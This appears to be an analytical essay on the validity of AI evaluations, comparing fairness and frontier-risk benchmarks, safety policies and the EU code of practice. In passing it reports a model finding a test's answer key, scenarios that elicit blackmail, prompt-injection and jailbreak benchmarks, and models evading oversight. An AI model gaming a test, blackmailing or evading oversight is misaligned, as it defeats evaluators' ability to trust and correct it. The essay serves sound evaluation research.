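Technical concepts can be disputed too. Wallach and colleagues give the example of regurgitation, in which a model reproduces pieces of its training data. Some researchers count any such output, while others count only data that an attacker could extract efficiently. Evaluators must also decide whether a copied passage has to be 30 or 50 tokens long, and whether a translation counts. A novelist and a developer in a copyright dispute may prefer different definitions.

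Anyone who measures a disputed concept has to include some of its meanings and leave out others, so Wallach and colleagues want an explicit definition that users, policymakers and members of marginalised groups can debate. They call people who know a harm from their own lives "experiential experts". These people may notice what other experts miss, as when people with disabilities objected to the word "inspirational". They also have a stake in the result. If evaluators consult them only after fixing the definition, they may feel that the important decision was made without them.

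Including affected people also changes how evaluators treat disagreement. Suppose ten annotators judge whether a reply demeans a group, and only the two who belong to that group say it does. A majority vote would record the reply as harmless. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that evaluators should treat systematic disagreement between demographic groups as signal rather than noise, because it reveals whose values a test favours.

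Frontier-risk researchers have good reasons to rely on specialists. Whether a model's advice would get a student past a difficult step in making a virus is a technical question that a public consultation wouldn't answer. Everyone is a potential victim of a pandemic, so there is also no obvious group to consult for its experience of the harm.

Specialists have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable. A virologist can estimate how much a model raises the chance of an outbreak, but her expertise doesn't extend to whether faster medical research would be worth that risk.

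### Whether consequences count

Messick held that validity covers both the evidence for what a score means and the consequences of using it. He said this added nothing new to testing, because "validity judgments are value judgments" whether or not testers admit it. Even deciding what counts as an error involves a choice about what the test should measure. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers regard it as part of a broader ability they call "mathematical power". Similarly, an evaluator who removes unfamiliar dialect from a chatbot test as noise has decided that understanding dialect isn't part of answering well.

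Messick also had a practical reason for studying consequences, since people who try to predict side effects are more likely to look for them. But he counted bad consequences against a test's validity only if they came from a flaw in the measurement. Shepard (2016) defends a broad definition of validity that includes important aspects of how people use a test. She adds that an official definition helps even those who reject it, because they have to acknowledge when they depart from it.

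Wallach and colleagues consider the consequences of measurement as well as its flaws, including the effects on the people who do the measuring. Annotators may burn out, or earn too little for reading distressing text. Studying three social groups also gives other groups lower priority, which may reinforce existing inequality.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) presents the main opposing view, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A thermometer meets this definition because temperature exists and changes in it change the reading, however people use that reading. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how the attribute produces the score, instead of how the attribute relates to other attributes.

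On this view, underpaying annotators is wrong but has nothing to do with validity. If they would have made the same judgements for a fair wage, the count of demeaning replies is just as accurate.

Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, separate three questions: whether a test measures what its makers intend, whether anyone has good evidence that it does, and whether people should use it. They argue that a good answer to one cannot make up for a bad answer to another, so accurate measurement doesn't excuse an unjust use, for example. They also point out the lack of evidence that anyone has ever produced the single overall judgement that the broad view of validity requires.

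The narrow definition is hard to apply to many AI tests because the attribute being measured may not be a single thing. Borsboom and Wijsen admit that this is a problem for most educational tests, which measure a mixture of knowledge. A demeaning-text score that adds up insults and comparisons to animals and diseases is also a mixture. The definition is even harder to apply to catastrophic risk, which depends on attackers and defences as well as the model. A test of whether a model can exploit a known software flaw fits the definition much better.

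The two sides would agree about many real cases. Both would reject, for example, the hospital model that used costs to measure health needs. Borsboom and colleagues could say that access to care affected the scores, and Messick could say that the widening racial disparity was a sign of this fault. Neither side would call an accurate test invalid just because someone misused it.

They differ over whether an evaluator who has not looked at consequences has finished validating the test. The narrow definition is clearer, but it leaves the consequences for someone else to examine. That is risky when one company builds the model, tests it and decides whether to release it, because there may be no one else to examine them. An evaluator can avoid the problem by keeping Borsboom and Wijsen's three questions separate and publishing an answer to each.

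### Anthropic's first safety policy as a measurement

*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies measurement theory to version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A measurement model links something that can't be observed directly to things that can, as when a statistical tool uses criminal records to estimate the risk of reoffending. In the policy, the hidden quantity is catastrophic risk, and the observable indicators include a model's abilities, its results on weapons-related tasks and what red teams find. The policy uses these indicators to assign an AI Safety Level, starting at level 1 for systems such as chess programs. The levels are valid if they match the real risk, and reliable if different evaluators would assign the same one.

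Kasirzadeh's analysis is conceptual. She did not ask several evaluators to classify the same model, and nobody can check the levels against disasters that have not happened. But many of her objections concern the policy's wording, so readers can check how well Anthropic's current version, 3.4, addresses them.

One objection concerns the figures that Version 1.0 gave as examples of a catastrophe, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kasirzadeh asks what justifies such figures and who has the authority to set them. A developer might argue for a higher death threshold so that its own model falls into a lower category. The figures may also imply a value for human life. If 2,000 deaths and $200 billion in damage are equally bad, one death is equivalent to $100 million. Shevlane and colleagues' slightly earlier definition of extreme harm uses the same range of damage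 but tens of thousands of deaths. With 20,000 deaths and the same $200 billion, one death would be equivalent to $10 million.

The weapons thresholds in version 3.4 depend on what a model could help people do, which is easier to test than whether it would cause a given number of deaths. But one threshold refers to weapons with "catastrophic potential" and another to effects on the scale of COVID-19, so someone still has to decide how much harm counts as catastrophic. Choosing COVID-19 as the benchmark needs as much justification as choosing a number of deaths, even though a recent pandemic is easier to picture.

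Kasirzadeh also objects that version 1.0 covered only devastation "directly caused by an AI model". This leaves out cases in which AI is one cause among several, such as an arms race between states or a gradual loss of trust in democratic institutions. It also leaves out groups of models that are each below the threshold but dangerous together.

Version 3.4 goes a little further, because its threshold for automated research depends partly on the pace of progress across the whole field, which no single model determines. But neither that threshold nor the weapons thresholds would detect a loss of trust in elections. Shevlane and colleagues defended a similar omission by arguing that testing a model reveals little about harms whose causes lie mostly outside it. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating long causal chains but acknowledges that predicting indirect effects is enormously complex. She has identified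 a real gap, but nobody has yet developed a way to measure these effects.

Kasirzadeh's objection to open-ended levels has held up well. Version 1.0 left the details of level 4 and above for later, and she warned that undefined levels could keep changing and let developers put off safeguards. Something close to this happened at OpenAI in 2026, when GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level before the company had specified the safeguards that level required.

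Anthropic has since dropped its preset lists of safeguards for future models and now asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. This replaces the earlier uncertainty about the higher levels with uncertainty about the standard of proof, because neither the company nor its critics can know in advance how strong the argument has to be.

Kasirzadeh worries about false negatives, in which a developer puts a dangerous model at too low a level. This could happen if the developer considers too few threats or tests each model in isolation. She proposes tying developers' financial obligations to the accuracy of their classifications and setting up diverse oversight panels to refine the criteria.

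Under version 3.4, Anthropic's own executives decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, with outside review only in some cases. It is reasonable to worry about this arrangement because METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

Kasirzadeh wants international working groups to set the thresholds, with members including ethicists, economists and policymakers as well as AI researchers. This would broaden the range of experts but still give affected people less say than Wallach and colleagues want.

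### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Frontier-risk evaluators have two main reasons to keep part of their work secret. The first is that test materials can help attackers, as Shevlane and colleagues noted. A precise definition of "help with a weapon", for example, might have to list the steps at which novices usually fail. The second is that published questions can end up in training data, or a model can find the answer key during the test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. The second reason also applies to fairness tests, but the first applies much less, because a list of demeaning expressions would be little help in building a weapon.

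Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a test covers the concept it is meant to measure. When METR's researchers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, they thought less of the company's monitoring.

Keeping questions secret is also different from hiding who has seen them. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark built by Epoch AI, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. The two organizations had agreed not to reveal their partnership until o3 was announced, and they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the questions. Hiding such a partnership doesn't protect the public from attackers, and it keeps readers from learning of a reason to doubt the score.

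As a compromise, a developer could publish its definition of the harm and show the test questions only to vetted reviewers. The definition would cover the kind of attacker the developer has in mind, the help that attacker would otherwise have, and the level of risk the developer will tolerate. The public could then debate the value judgements, and specialists could check whether the questions match the definition. The compromise would be incomplete because the definition itself contains some of the dangerous detail. It would also depend on reviewers who can publish criticism without the developer's permission.

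### Flaws in stereotype benchmarks

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined four benchmarks made up of pairs of contrasting sentences: StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender. An invented example is "Old people forget things" and "Young people forget things". In one common design, researchers measure how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence.

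Blodgett and colleagues treated each benchmark as a measurement model and catalogued the ways it could fail to measure stereotyping. They found that it was often unclear what the benchmarks measured, and that they contained ambiguities and relied on unstated assumptions.

In the invented pair, for example, one annotator might call the first sentence a stereotype and another might call it a true generalisation, because memory does tend to decline with age. Wallach and colleagues point out that StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs relied on crowdworkers without giving them a definition precise enough to settle such questions.

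Flawed pairs can make a biased model look fairer than it is. Suppose a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in 80% of sound pairs but chooses at random in flawed ones. If half the pairs are flawed, its score is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. A second model that prefers the stereotyped sentence in 60% of sound pairs would score 55%, so a real gap of 20 points shrinks to 10. If the flawed pairs instead push models in one direction, for example because the stereotyped sentences are shorter, the score could overstate or understate the bias.

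These findings also complicate Lum and colleagues' result that short tests did not predict bias in stories and other realistic texts. The tests' artificial format may explain that result, but some of the tests used WinoBias, whose items may be poor measures of stereotyping in any format.

Blodgett and colleagues looked at only four benchmarks, all from 2018 to 2020 and all built from sentence pairs. Their list of flaws is good evidence against trusting those scores, but it doesn't show how much fixing the flaws would change a model's score, or that other benchmark designs have the same problems.

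### Two reviews of benchmarks

Poor definitions are common outside fairness too. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues systematically reviewed 445 articles about language-model benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. According to Branford and Kraft, more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition or no definition at all. Slightly under half had no reported validation, either by reasoned justification or by empirical evidence. Bean and colleagues published a checklist for designing better benchmarks.

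The figure on definitions counts benchmarks that give no definition together with those whose definition is clear but contested. Readers have to guess what the first kind measures, but the second may be sound if its makers say which meaning they chose. A benchmark with no reported validation may still be good, since its makers may have checked it without saying so or been lucky. These figures therefore don't support Branford and Kraft's conclusion that many benchmarks are "largely useless", but they do show that readers often have no published reason to believe that a score means what it is supposed to mean.

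Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, using a broad definition of safety that included bias, toxic language and resistance to attack. They coded each benchmark for the risks it covered, how it scored them and how it linked its scores to the real world.

| Feature | Benchmarks (out of 210) |
|---|---|
| Tests only for known risks, with triggers fixed in advance | 170 (81%) |
| Relies mainly or entirely on a pass–fail rate | 166 (79%) |
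| Uses isolated exchanges of a single turn | 143 (68%) |
| Grounds its definitions or stand-ins in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 (38%) |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 (17%) |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 (7%) |

A pass–fail rate can hide how severe a model's failures are. Two models that each fail five prompts out of 100 get the same score, even if one model's failures are mild insults and the other's include instructions for poisoning someone. Yu and colleagues note that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm users encounter, and that few researchers have checked how such scores relate to real outcomes.

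Only two of the benchmarks could reveal entirely unforeseen problems. One used language models to write new tests. The other let several models interact, which exposed failures such as herding, where the models copy one another.

This narrowness is partly due to the format, because fixed questions make it easier to compare models. The review did not cover the uplift trials and expert attacks that inform many frontier-risk decisions. It counted design features, so it can't show how often badly designed benchmarks have led to wrong decisions.

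AIR 2024, Yu and colleagues' case study, shows that basing a definition of harm on recognised rules leaves open who should decide what counts as harm. Its makers drew its risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 corporate policies. This makes clear whose values the benchmark uses and makes the results useful to companies that have to follow those rules. But its makers have not set up a way for affected communities to propose changes, so the benchmark may never test for a harm that governments and companies overlook.

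### Whether safety scores measure capability

A developer choosing a model to act as an agent may want to compare candidates by a single safety score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested whether four agent-safety benchmarks could stand in for one another in this role, and how closely their scores followed general knowledge. They ran the benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025:

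- *R-Judge* asks a model to read records of what agents did and decide whether each record is unsafe.
- *InjecAgent* and *AgentDojo* test whether a model acting as an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads.
- *AgentHarm* tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks that take several steps.

Eighteen models completed all the benchmarks except AgentDojo, which has results for only five models. The three measures below run from 0 to 1, with higher scores indicating greater safety, and a different model came first on each.

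| Model | Doesn't complete harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | Resists planted instructions (InjecAgent) | Recognises harmless records (R-Judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm but last at recognising harmless records, classifying 96% of them as unsafe. The benchmarks test different behaviour, so this difference doesn't make any of them invalid, but developers may choose different models depending on which score they use.

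R-Judge's main score also has a serious flaw. It uses F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a program calls every record unsafe, its recall is 1. Its precision is 0.527, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore

2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69.

Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. F1 does not directly count correct judgements of harmless behaviour, so it suits someone who worries only about missed dangers. Anyone who also cares about false alarms needs to see how the model did on harmless records.

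Wang and colleagues tested whether the scores simply reflected capability by comparing them with results on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. They used rank correlations, which are 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and around 0 if there is no relationship. For R-Judge, the correlation with MMLU depended on the metric. It was 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model identified as safe.

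Knowledge had no consistent relationship with two other measures of safety. Among the original models, the more knowledgeable ones tended to do worse in fictional scenarios designed to elicit blackmail or information leaks (−0.44), but the correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers added newer models. Resistance to jailbreaks had almost no correlation with knowledge among the original models (0.08) and a modest one in the larger set (0.34).

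AgentHarm provided the best evidence that a benchmark tracked its concept. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97) between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks. The two should correlate, because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. The result supports AgentHarm as a measure of that behaviour, but not of safety in general.

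These correlations come from few models, each run only once on each benchmark. With the first seven models, Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and recognising harmless records (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (0.02). They planned later stages after seeing earlier results and therefore call the whole analysis exploratory. MMLU and GPQA don't test planning or tool use, so other kinds of capability might explain more of the safety scores. All the models tested on the four benchmarks are now at least a year old.

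### Shared faults and separate ones

Fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers both build tests from unclear definitions and then report the results too simply. Yu and colleagues found pass–fail scoring in benchmarks for both bias and resistance to attack. Both fields can address these problems in mostly the same ways, by defining the concept, checking the score against other evidence and reporting the uncertainty.

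Other faults come from what each community chose to study. Stereotype tests depend on annotators' ideas of what a stereotype is, and hiring more annotators won't help if the definition doesn't settle what counts as one. Tests of harmful tasks avoid some of this difficulty because a task often has a clear end point. But AgentHarm scores a model that tries to do harm and fails the same as one that refuses. That may be acceptable in a test of what a model can do now, but it is misleading about what the model tends to do, and the next version could succeed at the same attempt. AgentHarm records refusals separately, so evaluators could report them alongside the scores.

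Competition for good scores affects both communities. Ulurmak and Kurban, who surveyed 373 studies, connect this competition to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A developer could train a model to pass a stereotype test without changing the stories it writes, or to refuse familiar questions about weapons without making it refuse new ones.

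When developers train models for a test, the consequences of testing become relevant even to Borsboom and colleagues' narrow definition of validity, which requires changes in the attribute to cause changes in the score. Such training can raise scores while the attribute stays the same. A benchmark that was valid when researchers published it can therefore stop being valid because of how people use it, and an evaluator who never looks at that use may not notice.

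## Frameworks that try to serve both standards

Several groups have written evaluation rules or procedures that can cover both social harms and catastrophic risks. They agree fairly easily on what makes a test rigorous, but find it harder to settle which harms a developer must test for and what to do when a safeguard against one harm causes another.

### A legal standard of rigour

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, has the most legal weight of these attempts. Signing it is voluntary. A company that follows the code can cite it as evidence of complying with the EU's AI Act, although the evidence isn't conclusive. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

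Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of the testing rules in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. The rules apply only to developers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Full evaluations of these models must have internal validity (accuracy in the test setting), external validity (being a good proxy for behaviour elsewhere) and reproducibility (consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, so other researchers can check them). All three definitions closely follow, in places almost word for word, those Paskov and colleagues proposed in a 2024 paper aimed partly at the people drafting the code.

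The examples of good practice would satisfy researchers from both communities. To show internal validity, a developer can report how often annotators agreed, which matters in any test for demeaning text. The developer can also use techniques that make it harder for the model to evade oversight, which matters if the model might be hiding an ability. Large samples and enough statistical power help with either kind of test.

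The code omits Paskov and colleagues' fourth property, portability, which means that different institutions can easily run the same test on their own equipment. Its definition of external validity also leaves out whether a test captures its concept, which they had included. This second omission probably matters more for discrimination than for cyberattacks, since few people will dispute whether a model broke into a computer. A test of stereotyping could be accurate, reproducible and a good guide to the model's everyday replies, yet still count the wrong things as stereotypes. The code does require methods that suit the risk and evaluators who know the subject, which may expose some of these mistakes.

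Paskov and colleagues also warned that fixed standards would become outdated, and wanted a taskforce of independent researchers to keep them current. The existing taskforce has a different membership and purpose. The companies that signed the code set it up to help them apply the code consistently, and the EU's AI Office chairs it.

The rules on elicitation come closest to combining the two standards. Developers must get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in their threat scenario could. They must also test the model the way they expect people to use it. A developer can't meet both requirements by testing only a bare model with simple questions, or only a polished product with cooperative users.

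But "expected use" in this rule mainly concerns software. A developer matches it by giving the model the tools and supporting programs it will have in real products. The rule does not require the testers to resemble the model's users, or the developer to compare how different groups fare, so a model could be tested with the right tools but only on messages in standard English.

### Four named risks and a list of examples

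The code treats four risks as systemic in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. For each, the developer must define measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do, including at least one tier above the model's current level.

When developers consider what else might go wrong, they must draw on a list of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health and animal welfare. Discriminatory bias also appears among the model tendencies that could be a *source* of systemic risk. Developers must therefore consider discrimination, but they have to carry out the full analysis only if they conclude that the risk is systemic.

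A developer could easily conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker systems discriminate too. The hospital model that used costs to measure health needs had no advanced capabilities. A developer could argue that its new model would spread discrimination to far more people, but the developer has little reason to make that argument against itself.

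Other parts of the code can also cover social harms. Developers may gather background information through surveys and consultations with vulnerable groups, or choose other methods. The fourth named risk includes manipulation that exploits people's protected characteristics. After harm has occurred, developers must also report serious incidents in which their model led to a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. They have 15 days to do so, compared with two days for a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

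The chapter's narrow scope is defensible. It covers models, not the products built on them, and other EU laws complement it. An employer's hiring tool is probably easier to test for discrimination than the underlying model, because the evaluator knows who is applying and for what. But the narrow scope weakens any claim that the code serves both communities equally, and the employer may be unable to fix a fault that comes from the model's training.

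This narrowness could affect regulation outside Europe. Soon after the code appeared, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the chapter was the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and that it might shape expectations worldwide. If it does, other regulators may copy the list of four risks along with the definitions of validity.

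The EU AI Office's powers to enforce the underlying law took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Officials are still working out what the code requires. In October the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how developers should divide responsibility for managing risk among their staff.

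### Starting from the claim

A regulator has to name the risks it cares about, but researchers can design a procedure that works for any risk. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes one in which the evaluator writes down the claim someone wants to make and then works out what evidence it needs. Chouldechova and colleagues' template helps an evaluator specify what to measure, while this procedure also helps someone who already has a score work out what they can fairly conclude from it.

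The evaluator first asks whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on a textbook's questions, or an abstract concept, such as reasoning. The evaluator then asks whether the test measured that same thing.

| The claim is about | The test measured | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Something measurable | The same thing | The test covers the relevant cases, and the result holds in other settings |
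| Something measurable | Something else | The above, and the score predicts the thing in the claim |
| An abstract concept | A stand-in for it | All of the above where possible, and the score agrees with other measures of the concept but not with measures of unrelated ones |

The consequences of using the score matter in every row. The main worked example is GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer questions of this kind, because experts wrote them, although the experts may have neglected some subfields. Claiming that the model can answer scientific questions in general would require evidence that GPQA scores predict results elsewhere, such as on real graduate exams. Claiming that it has general reasoning ability would require much more, including a way to separate reasoning from memorised facts. Salaudeen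 and colleagues find that the GPQA paper doesn't provide this evidence, but they would still use the test for the narrower claim.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on what would happen if the claim were wrong. A claim about reasoning needs stringent evidence and independent replication if the model will help decide which patients doctors see first, but much less if the model will solve puzzles in a game. The developer and others with a stake in the decision should agree on how much risk they will accept before they review the evidence.

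Suppose our chatbot has a safety filter that blocks requests for dangerous help. The claim that the filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages belongs in the first row of the table, and a random sample of messages could support it. The claim that the filter is fair to speakers of every dialect belongs in the third row, because people have to decide what fairness means before anyone can test it.

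"No determined attacker can get past the filter" is harder to classify. The claim seems measurable because anyone could see an attacker succeed, but a test would have to cover all the relevant cases, including attacks that haven't been invented yet. The procedure correctly identifies what is missing but can't supply it. Asking for more evidence because the stakes are high doesn't help much if nobody knows what evidence would be enough.

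The procedure also relies on judgement, and Salaudeen and colleagues describe their own ratings of the GPQA claims as subjective. To support claims about abstract concepts, they want researchers to have what Cronbach and Meehl called a "nomological network", a map of how concepts relate to one another and to test scores. Psychologists have built such maps for human intelligence, but they mostly don't exist for AI.

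### From a score to a harm

A claim about a filter can be well supported without establishing whether anyone gets hurt. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper from Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks with the same main title, addresses this with a chain of ideas from safety engineering. A component of a system has attributes, which evaluators can measure. If an attribute goes outside safe limits, the system is in a hazardous state, which can lead to someone being harmed.

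They applied the chain only to measures from AI ethics, but it also works for an attack. Here is the chain for the filter, with invented thresholds. The 20% limit would make sense only if other safeguards backed up the filter.

| Link | Wrong blocks | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | How wrong blocks fall across groups | How well the filter stops forbidden requests |
| Measure | Share of harmless messages blocked in each group | Attacker's chance of getting through within 20 tries |
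| Threshold | No group above 2% | No more than 20% |
| Hazard | Some people can't rely on the service | Someone gets help with a weapon |
| Harm | A person goes without advice they needed | People die in an attack |

An evaluator who writes out the chain can see which links have evidence. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 papers and found that most stopped near the top of the chain. Only 213 (26.9%) came with an explicit standard for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed what the threshold should be. They found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of a single component to a harm that users experienced. Only a few papers, all on energy and emissions, covered how harms build up over time.

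Most of these papers date from 2017 to 2023, before general-purpose chatbots dominated the field, and one researcher did most of the coding. A newer collection might look better. But frontier-risk evaluators also struggle with the last link, such as the step from laboratory uplift to actual outbreaks.

With enough money and access, researchers of social harms could often trace how a measured failure leads to harm, for example by following up with people whom a filter had wrongly blocked. Frontier-risk researchers can't wait for evidence of catastrophic harm. They have done more to develop thresholds, because developers have to decide whether to release a model. These thresholds are often vague, but crossing one triggers stronger safeguards, whereas a fairness score usually comes with no guidance on what to do if it is bad.

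### Joint evaluations at Google DeepMind

Combining fairness and catastrophic-risk testing within one company is easier than agreeing on a shared theory. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind evaluated its Gemini models for established harms, such as bias and privacy breaches, and emerging ones, such as help with biological weapons. It concludes that evaluating the two is "largely a shared enterprise", with similar methods, infrastructure and institutions.

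The best example is their division between development and assurance evaluations, which makes sense for any harm. The people building a model run development evaluations regularly to see whether it is improving. Assurance evaluations come before the decision to release and are independent of the development team. They use prompts that the team hasn't seen, so that nobody can tune the model to pass.

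The evaluators used human testers who adapted their approach during the conversation, because fixed prompts miss failures specific to one model. They also suggest drawing prompts from how customers already use a product, if its privacy policy allows. The two practices come from different ideas of what a test should represent, and a company can do both.

However, much of the testing measured the model's outputs as early signs of harm, often with automatic scoring. One tool was BBQ, a multiple-choice test of bias. Lum and colleagues' results are a reason to be careful with such short tests. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues themselves say that testing a model in isolation leaves out the people who use it, and that evaluators also need studies of people.

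Google DeepMind did not merge its decision-making to the same extent. A Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed work on ethical and safety grounds, while a separate council for artificial general intelligence focused on extreme risks. This helped at least one kind of fairness testing, because reviews of early models that handled both images and text showed that the company needed better ways to measure discrimination, and its researchers developed some.

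The account comes from the company itself and describes an arrangement that nobody compared with separate teams to see which found more problems. It is decent evidence that the two kinds of evaluation can share tools and staff, but weak evidence about what happens when their aims conflict.

### One filter, two standards

The imaginary filter shows how such a conflict arises. Suppose it wrongly blocks 0.8% of harmless messages from 90% of users and 2.8% from the other 10%, who write in a minority dialect. If everyone sends the same number of harmless messages, the overall rate of wrong blocks is 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 2.8% = 1%. The minority-dialect users send 10% of these messages but receive 28% of the wrong blocks. The filter must also withstand a determined attacker.

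One test set could partly serve both aims. It might contain 10,000 harmless messages, half of them in the dialect, and 1,000 forbidden requests, each written once in the standard language and once in the dialect. The developer would keep the result for every message. The filter would probably wrongly block about 40 of the 5,000 harmless messages in the standard language and about 140 of the 5,000 in the dialect. Anyone could use these counts to calculate the gap between the groups and, by weighting each group by its real share of use, the overall rate of 1%.

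The forbidden requests are useful to both communities too. If the filter misses 5% of them when they are plainly worded, a frontier-risk evaluator knows that a skilled attacker can do at least that well. If it misses more in the dialect, an attacker can switch to it. People would also only have to check the labels once.

The shared set can't establish how well the filter withstands someone who adapts. For that, the developer needs skilled people who can spend weeks looking for weaknesses. Their work won't produce a rate that applies to ordinary users.

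The shared set also cannot show how a wrong block affects someone. Some people will rephrase the question and get an answer within seconds, while others will give up or stop using the chatbot. Researchers would have to observe users and talk to those who left. They should also ask speakers of the dialect to check the "harmless" labels, because an outsider may mistake a joke or an idiom for a threat.

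These separate tests would measure how bad each problem is, but the developer would still have to choose a setting for the filter. Suppose each forbidden request now has a 5% chance of getting through, and a stricter setting would cut this to 2% but double the rate of wrong blocks. Another option is to keep the current setting and close any account after three blocks in a month. In the table, an ordinary user sends 100 harmless messages a month, the attacker has one account, and each message is an independent try.

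| | Current setting | Stricter setting | Current setting, accounts closed after three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages blocked, most users | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Harmless messages blocked, dialect speakers | 2.8% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Attacker gets through within 20 tries | 64% | 33% | 14% |
| Harmless accounts closed in a month, most users | None | None | 5% |
| Harmless accounts closed in a month, dialect speakers | None | None | 53% |

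The stricter setting roughly halves the attacker's chance of success on each try but widens the gap between the groups from two percentage points to four. It helps less against a patient attacker, whose chance of getting through within 100 tries would fall only from 99% to 87%. This modest improvement would leave all harmless users worse off, especially speakers of the dialect.

Closing accounts works much better against an attacker who can't easily open another. But it turns a small difference in wrong blocks into a very large difference in who can use the chatbot. Speakers of the dialect have 3.5 times as many messages wrongly blocked as other users, and they are about 11 times as likely to lose their accounts. An evaluator who tested only single messages would miss this, because the rates of wrong blocks in the first and third columns are identical.

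A fix for the fairness problem can also weaken security. The developer might use a looser setting for messages in the dialect, so that its speakers are blocked no more often than anyone else. If this raised a forbidden request's chance of getting through from 5% to 10%, an attacker writing in the dialect would have an 88% chance of success within 20 tries.

Some improvements involve no trade-off. If the filter blocks the dialect because its training data contained too little of it, adding examples could reduce the wrong blocks without letting through more attacks. The European code encourages developers to look for targeted safeguards like this, such as ones that reduce biological risks without unduly harming useful biomedical work. But its rules for testing safeguards concentrate on whether the safeguards work as planned, how people get round them and whether they will keep working, so a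 developer could follow the rules without ever counting the harmless people it had blocked.

### Bridging the fields without merging them

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, argue that problems like this one need AI safety and AI ethics researchers to work together. Their approach, "critical bridging", means stating openly where the two fields disagree while collaborating on problems that involve both. Researchers might jointly design an evaluation, or test a system by attacking it with both fields' methods. The alternatives they describe are attacking the other field, ignoring it, or sharing conferences and committees with it while talking past each other.

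To see how common each approach is, they used a language model to score 3,536 papers on how much each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 59 papers as critical bridging. Another 72 mentioned both fields' concerns without much direct engagement, and 32 were confrontational.

The 95.4% figure is less serious than it sounds, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage but give the same label to papers that simply have no reason to mention the other field. A paper on a faster way to detect software bugs, for example, may have no reason to discuss fairness. The scoring was also uncertain. The researchers' own scores for a sample of papers at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores.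 They also left out the label "sociotechnical AI safety", which they call a natural candidate for bridging.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's closer reading of the 163 papers that did engage is more useful. About three-quarters of those from each field dealt with what evidence a safety claim needs, so they think the largest opportunity for bridging the fields is a joint account of what evaluations can establish. Researchers in both fields have already made similar complaints about benchmarks that don't measure what they are supposed to.

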